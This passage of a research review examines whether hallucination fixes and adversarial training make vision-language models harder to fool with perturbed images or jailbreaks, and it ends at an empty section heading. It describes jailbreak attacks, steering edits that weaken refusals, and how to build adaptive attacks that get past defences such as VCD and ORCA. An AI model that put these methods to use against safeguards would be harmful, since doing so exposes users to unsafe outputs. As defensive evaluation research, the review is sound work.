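To isolate the effect of adversarial training, the right baseline would be an encoder with the same design, data and captions, trained without attacked images. Neither study includes one. CLIP is only a rough substitute, and in *Double Visual Defense* the mismatch probably favours the robust model, ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP is larger than CLIP, and half of its training captions were synthetic ones meant to describe images more fully. On clean MSCOCO photographs, it picked the right caption 68.4% of the time, against 58.0% for CLIP. Without adversarial training, an encoder with those advantages might have beaten CLIP on POPE. ΔCLIP scored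 1.1 points lower than CLIP, so adversarial training may have reduced its score by more than 1.1 points.

Image size also affects the comparison between ΔCLIP and CLIP. In the VQAv2 attack tests, ΔCLIP scored 74.8% on questions about clean images and CLIP scored 71.5%, but ΔCLIP used images 336 pixels wide while CLIP used images 224 pixels wide. In a separate test on clean images, CLIP at 336 pixels scored 76.6% and ΔCLIP scored 75.9%.

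The comparison with the same encoder under ordinary tuning is the cleanest of the four, and it favours adversarial training by a small margin. Each POPE split has 3,000 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.65 points for a single score near 85%, and each variant seems to have been trained only once. In the equivalent comparison in *Double Visual Defense*, the POPE score fell from 84.8% to 84.2% after adversarial tuning at 4/255.

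These models provide another test of the idea that unstable visual features cause hallucination. Malik and colleagues compared the projector's output for clean and attacked copies of the same image. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder after adversarial tuning. The features were far steadier under attack, but the POPE score was no better than with ordinary CLIP.

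### Which errors does the tuning change?

The studies report POPE mainly as F1 scores, without separate counts of missed and invented objects. On a split with 3,000 questions, a model that misses 350 objects and invents 62 has an F1 score of 84.8%. A model that misses 150 and invents 334, more than five times as many, has the same score. The near-tie with ordinary LLaVA could hide a similar difference in invented objects.

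The scores on separate splits reveal a little more. The splits use different absent objects, so if a change in training affects the F1 scores unequally, the reason should lie in how often the model invents objects. The table shows what happened when each team replaced ordinary tuning with tuning on attacked images:

| Change in F1 | Random | Popular | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, tuning at 4/255 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
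| Wang and colleagues, tuning at 8/255 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| Malik and colleagues, tuning at 4/255 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 |

The co-occurrence split had the worst result each time, as one would expect if tuning on attacked images made the model somewhat more likely to report a microwave because it sees a kitchen. When the training images are unreliable, the model can often guess the right answer from which objects usually appear together, and it could keep doing this on clean photographs.

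A general shift towards answering "yes" would produce a similar pattern, because the model would correctly confirm more real objects on every split and wrongly confirm absent ones mostly where they are plausible. This shift could explain the gain that Malik and colleagues found, as it explains some of VCD's gains. Comparing the yes rates before and after tuning would help to show whether it does. Some of these differences are also close to the noise, though the 3.2-point fall is probably too large to dismiss.

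One set of scores in *Double Visual Defense* looks wrong. FARE gets 75.5% on the random split, 78.0% on the popular split and 79.9% on the co-occurrence split, which is usually the hardest. Malik and colleagues found the usual order for FARE, with 78.6%, 77.2% and 75.4%. The columns in *Double Visual Defense* are probably reversed, which wouldn't change the average.

### Learning to prefer the right description

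Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *ADPO*, train only the encoder, but they do it through a complete VLM, so the language model's output determines what the encoder learns. To save computation they use a small VLM, which joins CLIP to a language model of 450 million parameters, and move the finished encoder to LLaVA-1.5 afterwards. The steps are:

1. Attack a training image with ten steps of PGD at 2/255, pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from what the original CLIP produces for the clean image.
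2. Have the VLM describe the clean image and the attacked one. Call the first description a and the second b.
3. Train the encoder so that a becomes more likely for the clean image and b less likely for the attacked one.
4. At the same time, make a more likely for the attacked image.

The third step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to make language models favour the answers people prefer. Its loss is

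loss = −log σ( β log[ π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x) ] − β log[ π(b | x + δ) ÷ π₀(b | x + δ) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under its starting version, β is 0.1, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The question is part of the input throughout. The loss falls as the model moves towards a and away from b, relative to where it started.

This loss discourages the bad description of the attacked image but doesn't encourage a good one, so the fourth step trains the model on the correct description, *a*. It weights each word of *a* in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, so a word with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with 0.1. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting because ordinary training on the correct description tends to overfit. When they used ordinary training instead, accuracy fell from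 73.6% to 70.0% on clean images and from 52.3% to 41.1% under attack.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | POPE F1 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.5% | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 80.8% | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| ADPO | 83.7% | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

ADPO lost only 0.8 points on POPE compared with CLIP, the smallest loss among the models in this section. But it had the smallest training budget, and FARE also lost less on POPE at a small budget. ADPO's lead over other robust encoders on POPE is narrow. The published results list one of those encoders twice, at 78.2% and 83.2%, so it's unclear which method scored within half a point of ADPO.

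ADPO may not reduce hallucination below its starting level, because it treats whatever the small VLM wrote about the clean image as the correct description. It teaches the model to be consistent, which preserves old mistakes along with correct answers. If the small VLM invented a microwave in the clean image, for example, training rewards the encoder for supporting the microwave on both the clean and attacked copies.

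ADPO's robustness gain may also depend on the attack used. Malik and colleagues tested ADPO with their stronger procedure and found that it did better than FARE but had similarly limited robustness. Wang and colleagues, a separate group, gained only about one point in Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning by adding captions to the FARE objective. By comparison, ADPO's 17-point lead over FARE at 2/255 would be remarkable if it persisted under the stronger attack.

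When Liu and colleagues updated the full VLM instead of the encoder alone, accuracy was slightly lower both on clean images (72.3%) and under attack (50.4%). They attribute this to poorer transfer to the larger model. More recent VLMs also kept their accuracy on clean images with ADPO. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, scored 84.1% on clean VQAv2 images, down from 84.3% before training, and 48.5% under attack. The POPE results cover only LLaVA.

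The attacks that still succeed against ADPO tend to be those whose false caption is close to the truth. In one example, a woman holds a white frisbee, and the attacked model reports a white plate. In another, a crowd walking down a busy street is described as playing there. These errors look very much like ordinary hallucinations that a VLM might produce without an attack. A robust encoder seems to block large changes of meaning first, which leaves the attacker with plausible mistakes like these.

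### Adversarial prompts instead of adversarial images

Some hallucination fixes call themselves adversarial without attacking any images. The opponent in training can be a rival model, for instance, or a misleading prompt. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs*, use prompts:

1. Collect pairs of responses, one that follows the image and one that reflects the language model's expectations.
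2. Compare the model's internal vectors for the two responses to find the clusters of parameters most prone to hallucination.
3. Optimise a prefix for the prompt that makes the model neglect the image as much as possible.
4. Fine-tune those clusters with the prefix in place, so that the model has to answer from the image anyway.

The method has the same structure as adversarial training, but the worst-case input is part of the prompt, and the image is unchanged. Hu and colleagues report that it reduces hallucination both when models generate text and when they choose between answers. They give no results for attacked images in the abstract.

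Training on these prefixes also teaches a model to rely on the image when the text suggests otherwise, which is nearly the opposite of learning from attacked images that small pixel details may be deceptive. Relying more on the image should help on clean photographs but can backfire when an attacker has altered the image. Running the same white-box image attack before and after the edit would show which effect is larger.

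## Do hallucination fixes also make models harder to jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks of VLMs use a picture that displays a harmful request as text. Unlike the adversarial images in the earlier sections, which work because the model misreads them, these pictures work only if the model reads the text correctly and then answers the request. Better vision could therefore make such an attack more likely to succeed.

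Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is better, but a model that refuses everything scores 0%, so the rate is hard to interpret without also knowing the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The evidence conflicts on whether hallucination fixes also make models harder to jailbreak. In one set of tests on VLMs, the fixes cut jailbreak success by about half or more. But in text-only models, edits that made answers more truthful made jailbreaks far more successful.

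### A theory that links jailbreaks and hallucinations

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, argue that the two failures are versions of the same optimisation problem. They describe each with a loss:

jailbreak loss = −log p(y* | input)

hallucination loss = Σᵢ [ −log Aᵢₜ + λ Σⱼ log Aᵢⱼ ], where j runs over every position except t

In the first, y* is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and the loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. In the second, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from output word i to input position j, t is a position the researchers choose, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This loss falls as attention moves to position t and away from everything else.

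Despite its name, the hallucination loss doesn't measure false statements. If position t holds the most relevant word in the question, the loss could fall while the answer improves. The loss also equates hallucination with misdirected attention, although *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that attention to the image is similar for invented and real objects.

Jin and colleagues then state two propositions. The first is that the two losses approach the same value as the model's output concentrates on the harmful answer and its attention concentrates on position t. The second is that the gradients of the two losses share a component that passes through the attention weights, so a change to the input that lowers one loss tends to lower the other.

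The first proposition requires λ to approach zero, but the second requires it to be large, so no single version of the loss satisfies both. Suppose position t gets 90% of the attention and ten other positions get 1% each. The first term of the hallucination loss is then 0.1, and the logarithms in the second term add up to −46. With λ at 0.001, the loss is about 0.06. With λ at 10, it is about −460, and it falls without limit as attention to the other positions shrinks.

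The proof of the first proposition is also circular, because it assumes the two losses are equal and then derives the conditions that would make them so. For example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a logit of 5 for the harmful word and 0 for every other word meets the proposition's condition on the output. The jailbreak loss for that word is then about 5.4, while the hallucination loss under the matching condition is close to zero.

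Jin and colleagues minimised each loss for 80 steps on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using 50 commonsense questions with image input disabled. Both losses fell on both models. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because an optimiser is supposed to lower whatever loss it is given. Jin and colleagues also suggest that the falling losses would show one process reducing both vulnerabilities, but a lower jailbreak loss means that the harmful answer has become more likely.

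The gradients of the two losses were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.93 for every λ from 0.1 to 100. This result is more interesting, but the experiment lacks a control. Any loss that depends on a transformer's output has a gradient that passes through the attention weights, so the gradient of a loss for producing a harmless sentence might have been just as similar.

### Cross-tests on two VLMs

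The practical tests don't depend on the theory. Jin and colleagues ran two attacks that use both image and text, FigStep and MML, against OPERA and VCD, the decoding fixes described earlier. They compared these with two dedicated jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, which add safety instructions to the prompt. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model and attack | No defence | OPERA | VCD | Goal Prioritization | AdaShield-Static |
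|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep | 82.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MML | 86.4% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 43.0% | 37.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, FigStep | 74.8% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, MML | 85.4% | 45.0% | 41.8% | 48.4% | 31.6% |

These effects are large. OPERA and VCD both did better than Goal Prioritization in all four tests, and VCD came within three points of AdaShield-Static in three of them.

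It isn't clear why the fixes worked. Neither contains any information about harm. A harmful request in the image might make the model more likely to comply or to refuse, and VCD, which is meant to amplify the image's influence, could strengthen either tendency. Changing the decoding method can also change a model's answers by itself, as the comparison with greedy decoding showed for captions. Jin and colleagues don't report which decoding method the undefended models used.

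Some of the prevented jailbreaks may have just been vaguer answers. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six hallucination fixes that work without retraining on three VLMs, and found that lower hallucination often came with less informative answers. A harmful answer without details might count as a failed attack even though the model never refused. How often this happened depends on the judge, which Jin and colleagues don't identify.

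They also didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests. The closest evidence is a test on HallusionBench, where OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers from 19.6% to 42.8% and VCD raised it to 35.6%. These gains show that the models weren't refusing everything. But questions about the sizes of circles don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could answer them all and still refuse to explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

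### Do jailbreak defences reduce hallucination?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether jailbreak defences reduce hallucinations. The two defences raised LLaVA-1.5's correctness on HallusionBench by 10.6 and 12.8 points, and MiniGPT-4's by 13.4 and 15.2. Gains on a second benchmark, AutoHallusion, ranged from 11.4 to 14.8 points. With 500 questions in each benchmark, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

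The defences could improve answers about optical illusions through instructions that aren't about safety. Goal Prioritization tells the model to write out its thoughts before it answers, and AdaShield-Static tells it to examine the image carefully. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a plain reminder to concentrate on the image also reduced GPT-4V's hallucinations. A fair control would keep these instructions and remove everything about harm.

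The starting scores are odd too. Guessing on HallusionBench's yes/no questions should give about 50%, but LLaVA-1.5 started at 19.6%. Jin and colleagues may have used a stricter score than their description suggests, or many of the original answers may have been unusable. In the second case, part of the gain could come from clearer answers.

### An independent test of VCD

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with a different set of jailbreaks and found no benefit. The model scored 37.4 unmodified and 28.5 with VCD, on a jailbreak scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer.

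The paper's figures for the unmodified model are inconsistent, so this apparent loss may not be real. A separate table lists that model's scores on the three jailbreak tasks as 56.9, 22.4 and 6.3, which average 28.5, the same as the score with VCD. The safest reading is that VCD made no difference, which still conflicts with the results from Jin and colleagues. The score of 56.9 is for requests displayed as text in an image, much like FigStep. If VCD had raised that score alone to 90, the average would have risen by 11 points.

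RLAIF-V, a hallucination fix that retrains the model on answers rated by other AI models, did better, scoring 56.4. That is a gain of 19 or 28 points, depending on which baseline is right. But greater truthfulness doesn't seem to explain the gain. Although the model's basic perception score rose from 66.9 to 74.6, both of its broader truthfulness scores fell, including a ten-point drop in the one for resisting misleading inputs. Learning from rated answers may have taught the model to refuse more often as well as to describe images better.

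### When truthfulness weakens refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in text-only models. They first tested two existing methods, ITI and TruthX, which change a model's internal vectors to make its answers more truthful. Both made Llama-3-8B more factually accurate, but also made it answer harmful requests more often.

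They then built a simpler edit of their own. They trained a small add-on to make the model give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and limited the add-on so that it could push the model's internal vectors in only one direction. Pushing the opposite way should make the model more truthful. The table shows what happened as they pushed harder. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests:

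| Push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench success | StrongReject success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

How much safety the model loses depends heavily on the strength of the edit. At strength 2, the edit barely reduced safety but also barely improved truthfulness. Whenever accuracy rose substantially, refusals collapsed.

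Mahmoud and colleagues explain this by an overlap in the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the right and wrong answers became:

influence = drop in log p(wrong answer) − drop in log p(right answer)

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the correct answer by 0.1, the head's influence is +0.4, so it supports the wrong answer. The researchers made the same comparison between refusals and harmful answers, and found that some of the heads that support false answers also support refusals. Suppressing these heads' support for false answers would then weaken refusals too. When the researchers disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, attack success rose considerably. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, though they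 were chosen partly because they support it.

A strong enough push in almost any direction might also disrupt refusals. One steered answer in the paper opens with the garbled words "I'm't excited", as though the edit had broken up an ordinary refusal. The study doesn't test this by pushing equally hard in a random direction. It also reports only a mild push towards hallucination, at strength 1, which lowered attack success on AdvBench to 0.2%.

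A model that answers more freely isn't necessarily more truthful, either. The paper's example of a truthful response to a sensitive question is a list of crime statistics, but four of the six rates have the digits 444 just before the decimal point, so they look invented.

Mahmoud and colleagues report the same trade-off in larger models. With ITI, success rates on AdvBench were 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The evidence is thin because they don't give the rates for the same models without ITI.

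### Protecting refusals during training

Their remedy applies to fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large number of simpler features, to find features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. During training, they remove the part of each update that would affect those features:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where g is the update and Π(g) is the part of it that lies along the refusal features. The model can still learn in every other direction.

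After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless commonsense questions, Llama-3-8B answered 9.23% of AdvBench's harmful requests. With the remedy, it answered 0.58%, slightly below the original model's 0.77%. Fine-tuning with LoRA alone is a fairer comparison, because the remedy also uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With LoRA alone, the model answered 2.88%.

The paper also claims a gain of about 19 points in average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning, from 56.15% to 75.09%. But the seven scores it lists for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about six points. LoRA alone scored slightly higher than the remedy, at 76.4%.

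Mahmoud and colleagues applied the remedy to training on commonsense questions, where it raised the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 34.8% to 36.5%. They didn't use it with the edit that had raised attack success to 74.8%, so this test doesn't show that the remedy can stop truthfulness edits from making models easier to jailbreak. They also didn't measure how often the protected model refuses harmless requests, so it's unclear whether it can still tell them from harmful ones.

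### Why a fix can help or harm

The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different kinds of truthfulness. An object hallucination is a claim the model shouldn't have made, so fixes often make a VLM more cautious, and that caution may carry over to harmful requests. The text-only study also counts withholding accurate information as a failure of truthfulness. An edit that makes a model more likely to give accurate information may also make it more likely to give information it should withhold. VCD doesn't fit this explanation well, since it mostly pushes models towards answering "yes".

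Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, offer a more precise explanation. Earlier research had found a refusal direction in language models, along which the internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests differ. If r is that direction and an edit adds αd to the model's vectors, the edit changes the refusal signal by

α(d · r)

With α at 2, the edit strengthens the signal by 1 if d · r is 0.5 and weakens it by 1 if d · r is −0.5. The edit's purpose doesn't determine whether d · r is positive or negative.

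Li and colleagues tested this on six text-only models with edits for nine traits. Steering towards flattery generally made jailbreaks more successful, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them less successful. For one type of attack, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between edits in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part of each edit reduced the effect on jailbreaks by only about 11% to 25%, so a single direction captures just part of the mechanism. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that edits for harmless purposes, such as formatting output, can also weaken refusals.

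The edits also changed how often the model refused harmless requests. An edit that overlapped strongly with the refusal direction made it refuse many more of them, and one that pointed the opposite way made it refuse fewer. A lower attack success rate can therefore mean that a model refuses more often in general, not that it is better at judging what is harmful. The VLM cross-tests don't rule this out. OPERA and VCD don't add a fixed vector, so Li and colleagues' explanation applies to them only by analogy, but measuring their effect along the refusal direction would be a useful test.

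### Small pixel changes are a separate problem

Neither finding says much about adversarial images. Jin and colleagues' cross-tests didn't use small pixel changes, and Mahmoud and colleagues' models didn't take images at all. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of resistance on LLaVA-1.5. Higher scores are better, and the adversarial score combines captions of attacked images with some attacks on text:

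| Change to the model | Jailbreak score | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| VCD | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| FARE encoder | 45.4 | 75.0 |
| Refusal training (VLGuard) | 97.6 | 34.4 |

Refusal training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but raised the adversarial score by only six points. The FARE encoder raised the adversarial score by 46.5 points but improved the jailbreak score much less. Evidently, a model can learn to refuse without getting more reliable at interpreting images. Refusal training also made the model often begin its answers with an apology, even when the task was only to identify risks in a picture.

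The two problems overlap when an attacker uses small pixel changes to jailbreak the model. A photograph might look harmless to a person but make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A robust encoder could limit how far the pixels shift the model's internal vectors, and a stronger tendency to refuse could mean that a larger shift is needed to make the model comply. To test whether a hallucination fix provides either protection, researchers could run models with OPERA and VCD on images made by an attacker who knows about the fix, and count how many harmless requests the models refuse.

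## Do the results carry over to current models and better-informed attackers?

Researchers have tested most hallucination fixes by attacking VLMs from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. More recent models still hallucinate, and slight changes to an image still fool them, but no study seems to have measured both failures on the same recent models. Researchers have also not tested any of the fixes described so far against an attack designed to get around it.

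### How often recent models hallucinate

Newer models clearly still invent objects. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), five open models wrongly answered "yes" for 12.6% to 15.9% of absent objects on the POPE co-occurrence split, with Qwen3-VL-8B at 13.1%. The older LLaVA-1.5 did so for only 130 of 1,500 absent objects (8.7%) in the Robust-LLaVA tests. The prompts may have differed, though, and LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "no", which lowers this rate but makes it miss objects that are present.

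A newer model can hallucinate more than its predecessor. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,170 questions that also cover misleading instructions and factual knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 32.7% of them, compared with 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.2 also hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1.

Models hallucinate much more often when the questions are harder. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired each of 258 photographs with an absent object that resembles something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. They tested ten models, five of them also in a reasoning mode. On average, the models were right 97.4% of the time about objects that were present and 77.8% of the time about the absent look-alikes. When the question implied that the look-alike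 was present, for example by asking where the magazine was, the models rejected the false premise only 43.5% of the time.

The five models with a reasoning mode did worse when they used it, with the rejection rate falling from 60.9% to 40.2%. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 74.8% without reasoning, but it was also used to choose the benchmark's object pairs, which may have raised its score.

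### How easily attackers fool them

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, attacked 24 models without access to any of them. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered photograph matched a different picture the attacker chose. With a budget of 16/255, the success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. It averaged 81.7% across the other 14, from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6.

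Success depends heavily on the budget and the attack. These are the averages for six of the commercial models under an attack from 2025 and the new one:

| Budget | M-Attack (2025) | O-Attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 81.4% |

At 16/255, the new attack also cut average accuracy on questions about images from 60.7% to 16.1%. Qwen 3.5 lost the most, falling 58 points to 20.5%, but it was still more accurate under attack than Grok 4.1, which fell only 31 points to 14.1%. More reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack, which succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

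*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's attack succeeded up to 97% of the time when the attacker could first query the target model, and up to 93% without any queries.

White-box attacks need smaller changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL with questions much like those in POPE. For 80.6% of images at 4/255, the model answered that the attacker's chosen object was present. For 38.2%, it also named that object as the main one and answered that the original object was absent. At 8/255, the figures were 98.3% and 64.4%. Results for Qwen2.5-VL were nearly the same.

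A model can look robust or vulnerable depending on how attack success is defined. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models with perturbation budgets of about 13/255 and above. They changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on every model. But at the smallest budget, they got the model to produce a false description of their choosing only 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and 41% on Granite-Vision.

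For comparison, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists 2023 attack success rates of 22% on Google's Bard and 45% on GPT-4V. The newer, higher rates don't show that commercial models have become easier to fool, because the attacks have improved and the tests differ.

### Are models that hallucinate less harder to fool?

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared 30 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found that most of its measures of trustworthiness were only weakly correlated. For example, GLM-4v-9B and Qwen2-VL had similar scores for basic truthfulness (66.1 and 68.7) but very different scores for adversarial robustness (70.9 and 39.0). Both measures are imperfect for this question, because the truthfulness score covers more than hallucination and the robustness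 score includes attacks on text.

A rough comparison is also possible for recent models, because PVFH-Bench and the 24-model attack study share six model families. The second column of this table shows how often models without reasoning correctly said that a look-alike object was absent, averaged over the sizes tested. The third shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Model family | Correct about absent look-alikes | Attack success at 16/255 |
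|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 81.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 4 | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Across the six model families, hallucinating less was only weakly associated with being harder to fool (rank correlation −0.3). The correlation strengthens to −0.9 without Gemma 3, which hallucinated the most but was the second hardest to fool. Six families are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two studies may have used different sizes or versions of each model.

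Even a strong correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, because models differ in several ways that affect both failures:

- **Model size.** A larger language model may know more but also follow misleading instructions more readily. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 made fewer object errors than a 7-billion-parameter one (36.4% against 39.4%), but it went along with misleading prompts far more often (51.5% against 27.0%). Size doesn't reliably protect against attacks either. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack on images and their captions succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and 33% on the smaller GPT-5 Nano.
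- **Image resolution.** Sharper images make small objects easier to recognise, but they also give an attacker more values to change. In the simplified model from earlier, doubling the width and height of a 224-pixel image raises the advantage of a coordinated change over random noise from about 388 times to about 776. A model that resizes its images may also blur an attack built at another resolution, and so look more robust than it is.
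- **Training data and encoder.** Training on photographs like those in POPE can raise a model's score there without making it any harder to attack. The encoder matters for transfer attacks, which often start from CLIP. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), one attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP but only 39% to 52% on three other encoders. Those encoders might be just as vulnerable to an attacker with full access. Qwen3-VL doesn't use CLIP, and the white-box attack worked well on it.

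*VIGOR* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models between scores on hallucination benchmarks and how well the models grounded their answers in the right visual evidence. That leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and the paper suggests that language priors, instruction tuning and model family account for some of it.

Changing one part of a single model avoids most of these problems. When Zhang and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's encoder with FARE, the model's adversarial score rose sharply, but its basic truthfulness score fell from 54.1 to 45.6. Malik and colleagues likewise measured POPE scores and robustness on versions of the same model. Both experiments measured how robust encoders affect hallucination. We would need a separate test to learn whether hallucination fixes make a recent model more robust, using attacks that take the fix into account.

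### Lessons from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradient, which attackers use to decide how to change each pixel. For example, rounding off pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding random noise makes it different on each run. These defences make harmful changes harder to find using the gradient, but the changes still exist.

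Athalye and colleagues got around this in two main ways. For steps such as rounding, they ran the real defence but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For random steps, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

Researchers then began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around 13 later defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13, so each attack had to be tailored to its defence. One defence combined several classifiers trained to differ from one another, which is similar to checking a VLM with several models.

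One simple warning sign from this work is an attack success rate that falls as the budget grows. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so it can't make a model safer. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but the success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% as they quadrupled the budget, so their attack probably failed to find the changes that work.

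Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the success rate of their own attack rose from 38% to 72%, while one older attack stayed at about 24%. Another older attack, which they had adapted for the task, never succeeded at any budget. Tested with only the older attacks, Qwen3-VL would have looked much safer than it is. But their attack didn't converge on LLaVA-1.5, even though other white-box attacks have reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

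### What an adaptive test of a fix must include

An adaptive attack has to target the final answer of the whole system, including every step that the fix adds. For visual contrastive decoding (VCD), this means including the noisy copy of the image. Let s be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". For an absent object, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

S(δ) = (1 + α) s(x + δ) − α × average over noise n of s(x + δ + n)

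Averaging over random noise patterns makes the attack work for most of them instead of just one. VCD's plausibility constraint is a hard cut-off, so the attacker would use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.

Such an attack could succeed against VCD even if it fails against the original model. Suppose the attacked image gives s = −0.3, so the original model correctly answers "no". If s averages −1.0 across the noisy copies and α is 1, VCD computes 2 × (−0.3) + 1.0 = 0.4 and answers "yes". The attacker only needs a change that shifts s more on the attacked image than on its noisy copies.

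OPERA penalises captions that form attention sinks, and *Mirage in the Eyes* tested it with an attack that creates them. An adaptive attacker would instead look for an image that makes a false caption likely without forming a sink, so OPERA's penalty would have little effect. Testing a retrained model against an adaptive attacker requires an attack built on the retrained weights, and testing LURE requires one that misleads both of its models. Much of the benefit of these fixes often disappeared in tests, even though the tests did not clearly include any of these adaptive attacks.

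Systems that check answers with several models need to be tested with an attack on all the models that affect the final answer. ORCA's developers argue that transfer attacks already attack all of its component models at once, because every component receives the same altered image. The checkers did receive altered images, but the attacks were optimised on other models and were not designed to make ORCA's components agree on the same false answer.

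ORCA's fixed rule for combining the object detector's answer with the caption would make some attacks quite easy. An attacker only has to fool the detector to make ORCA report a person who isn't there, though hiding a real person also requires fooling the VLM that writes the caption. The attacker doesn't need gradients from the language model that runs the process, because controlling the text it receives is enough.

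Attacking several models together can also reveal weaknesses they share. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, images built to attack both Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 fooled GPT-4o about 41% of the time, compared with about 13% for images built to attack Qwen-VL alone and about 16% for LLaVA-1.6 alone. An adaptive test of ORCA would optimise one image against the detector and all three question-answering models, then run the complete system on it.

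### A decisive experiment

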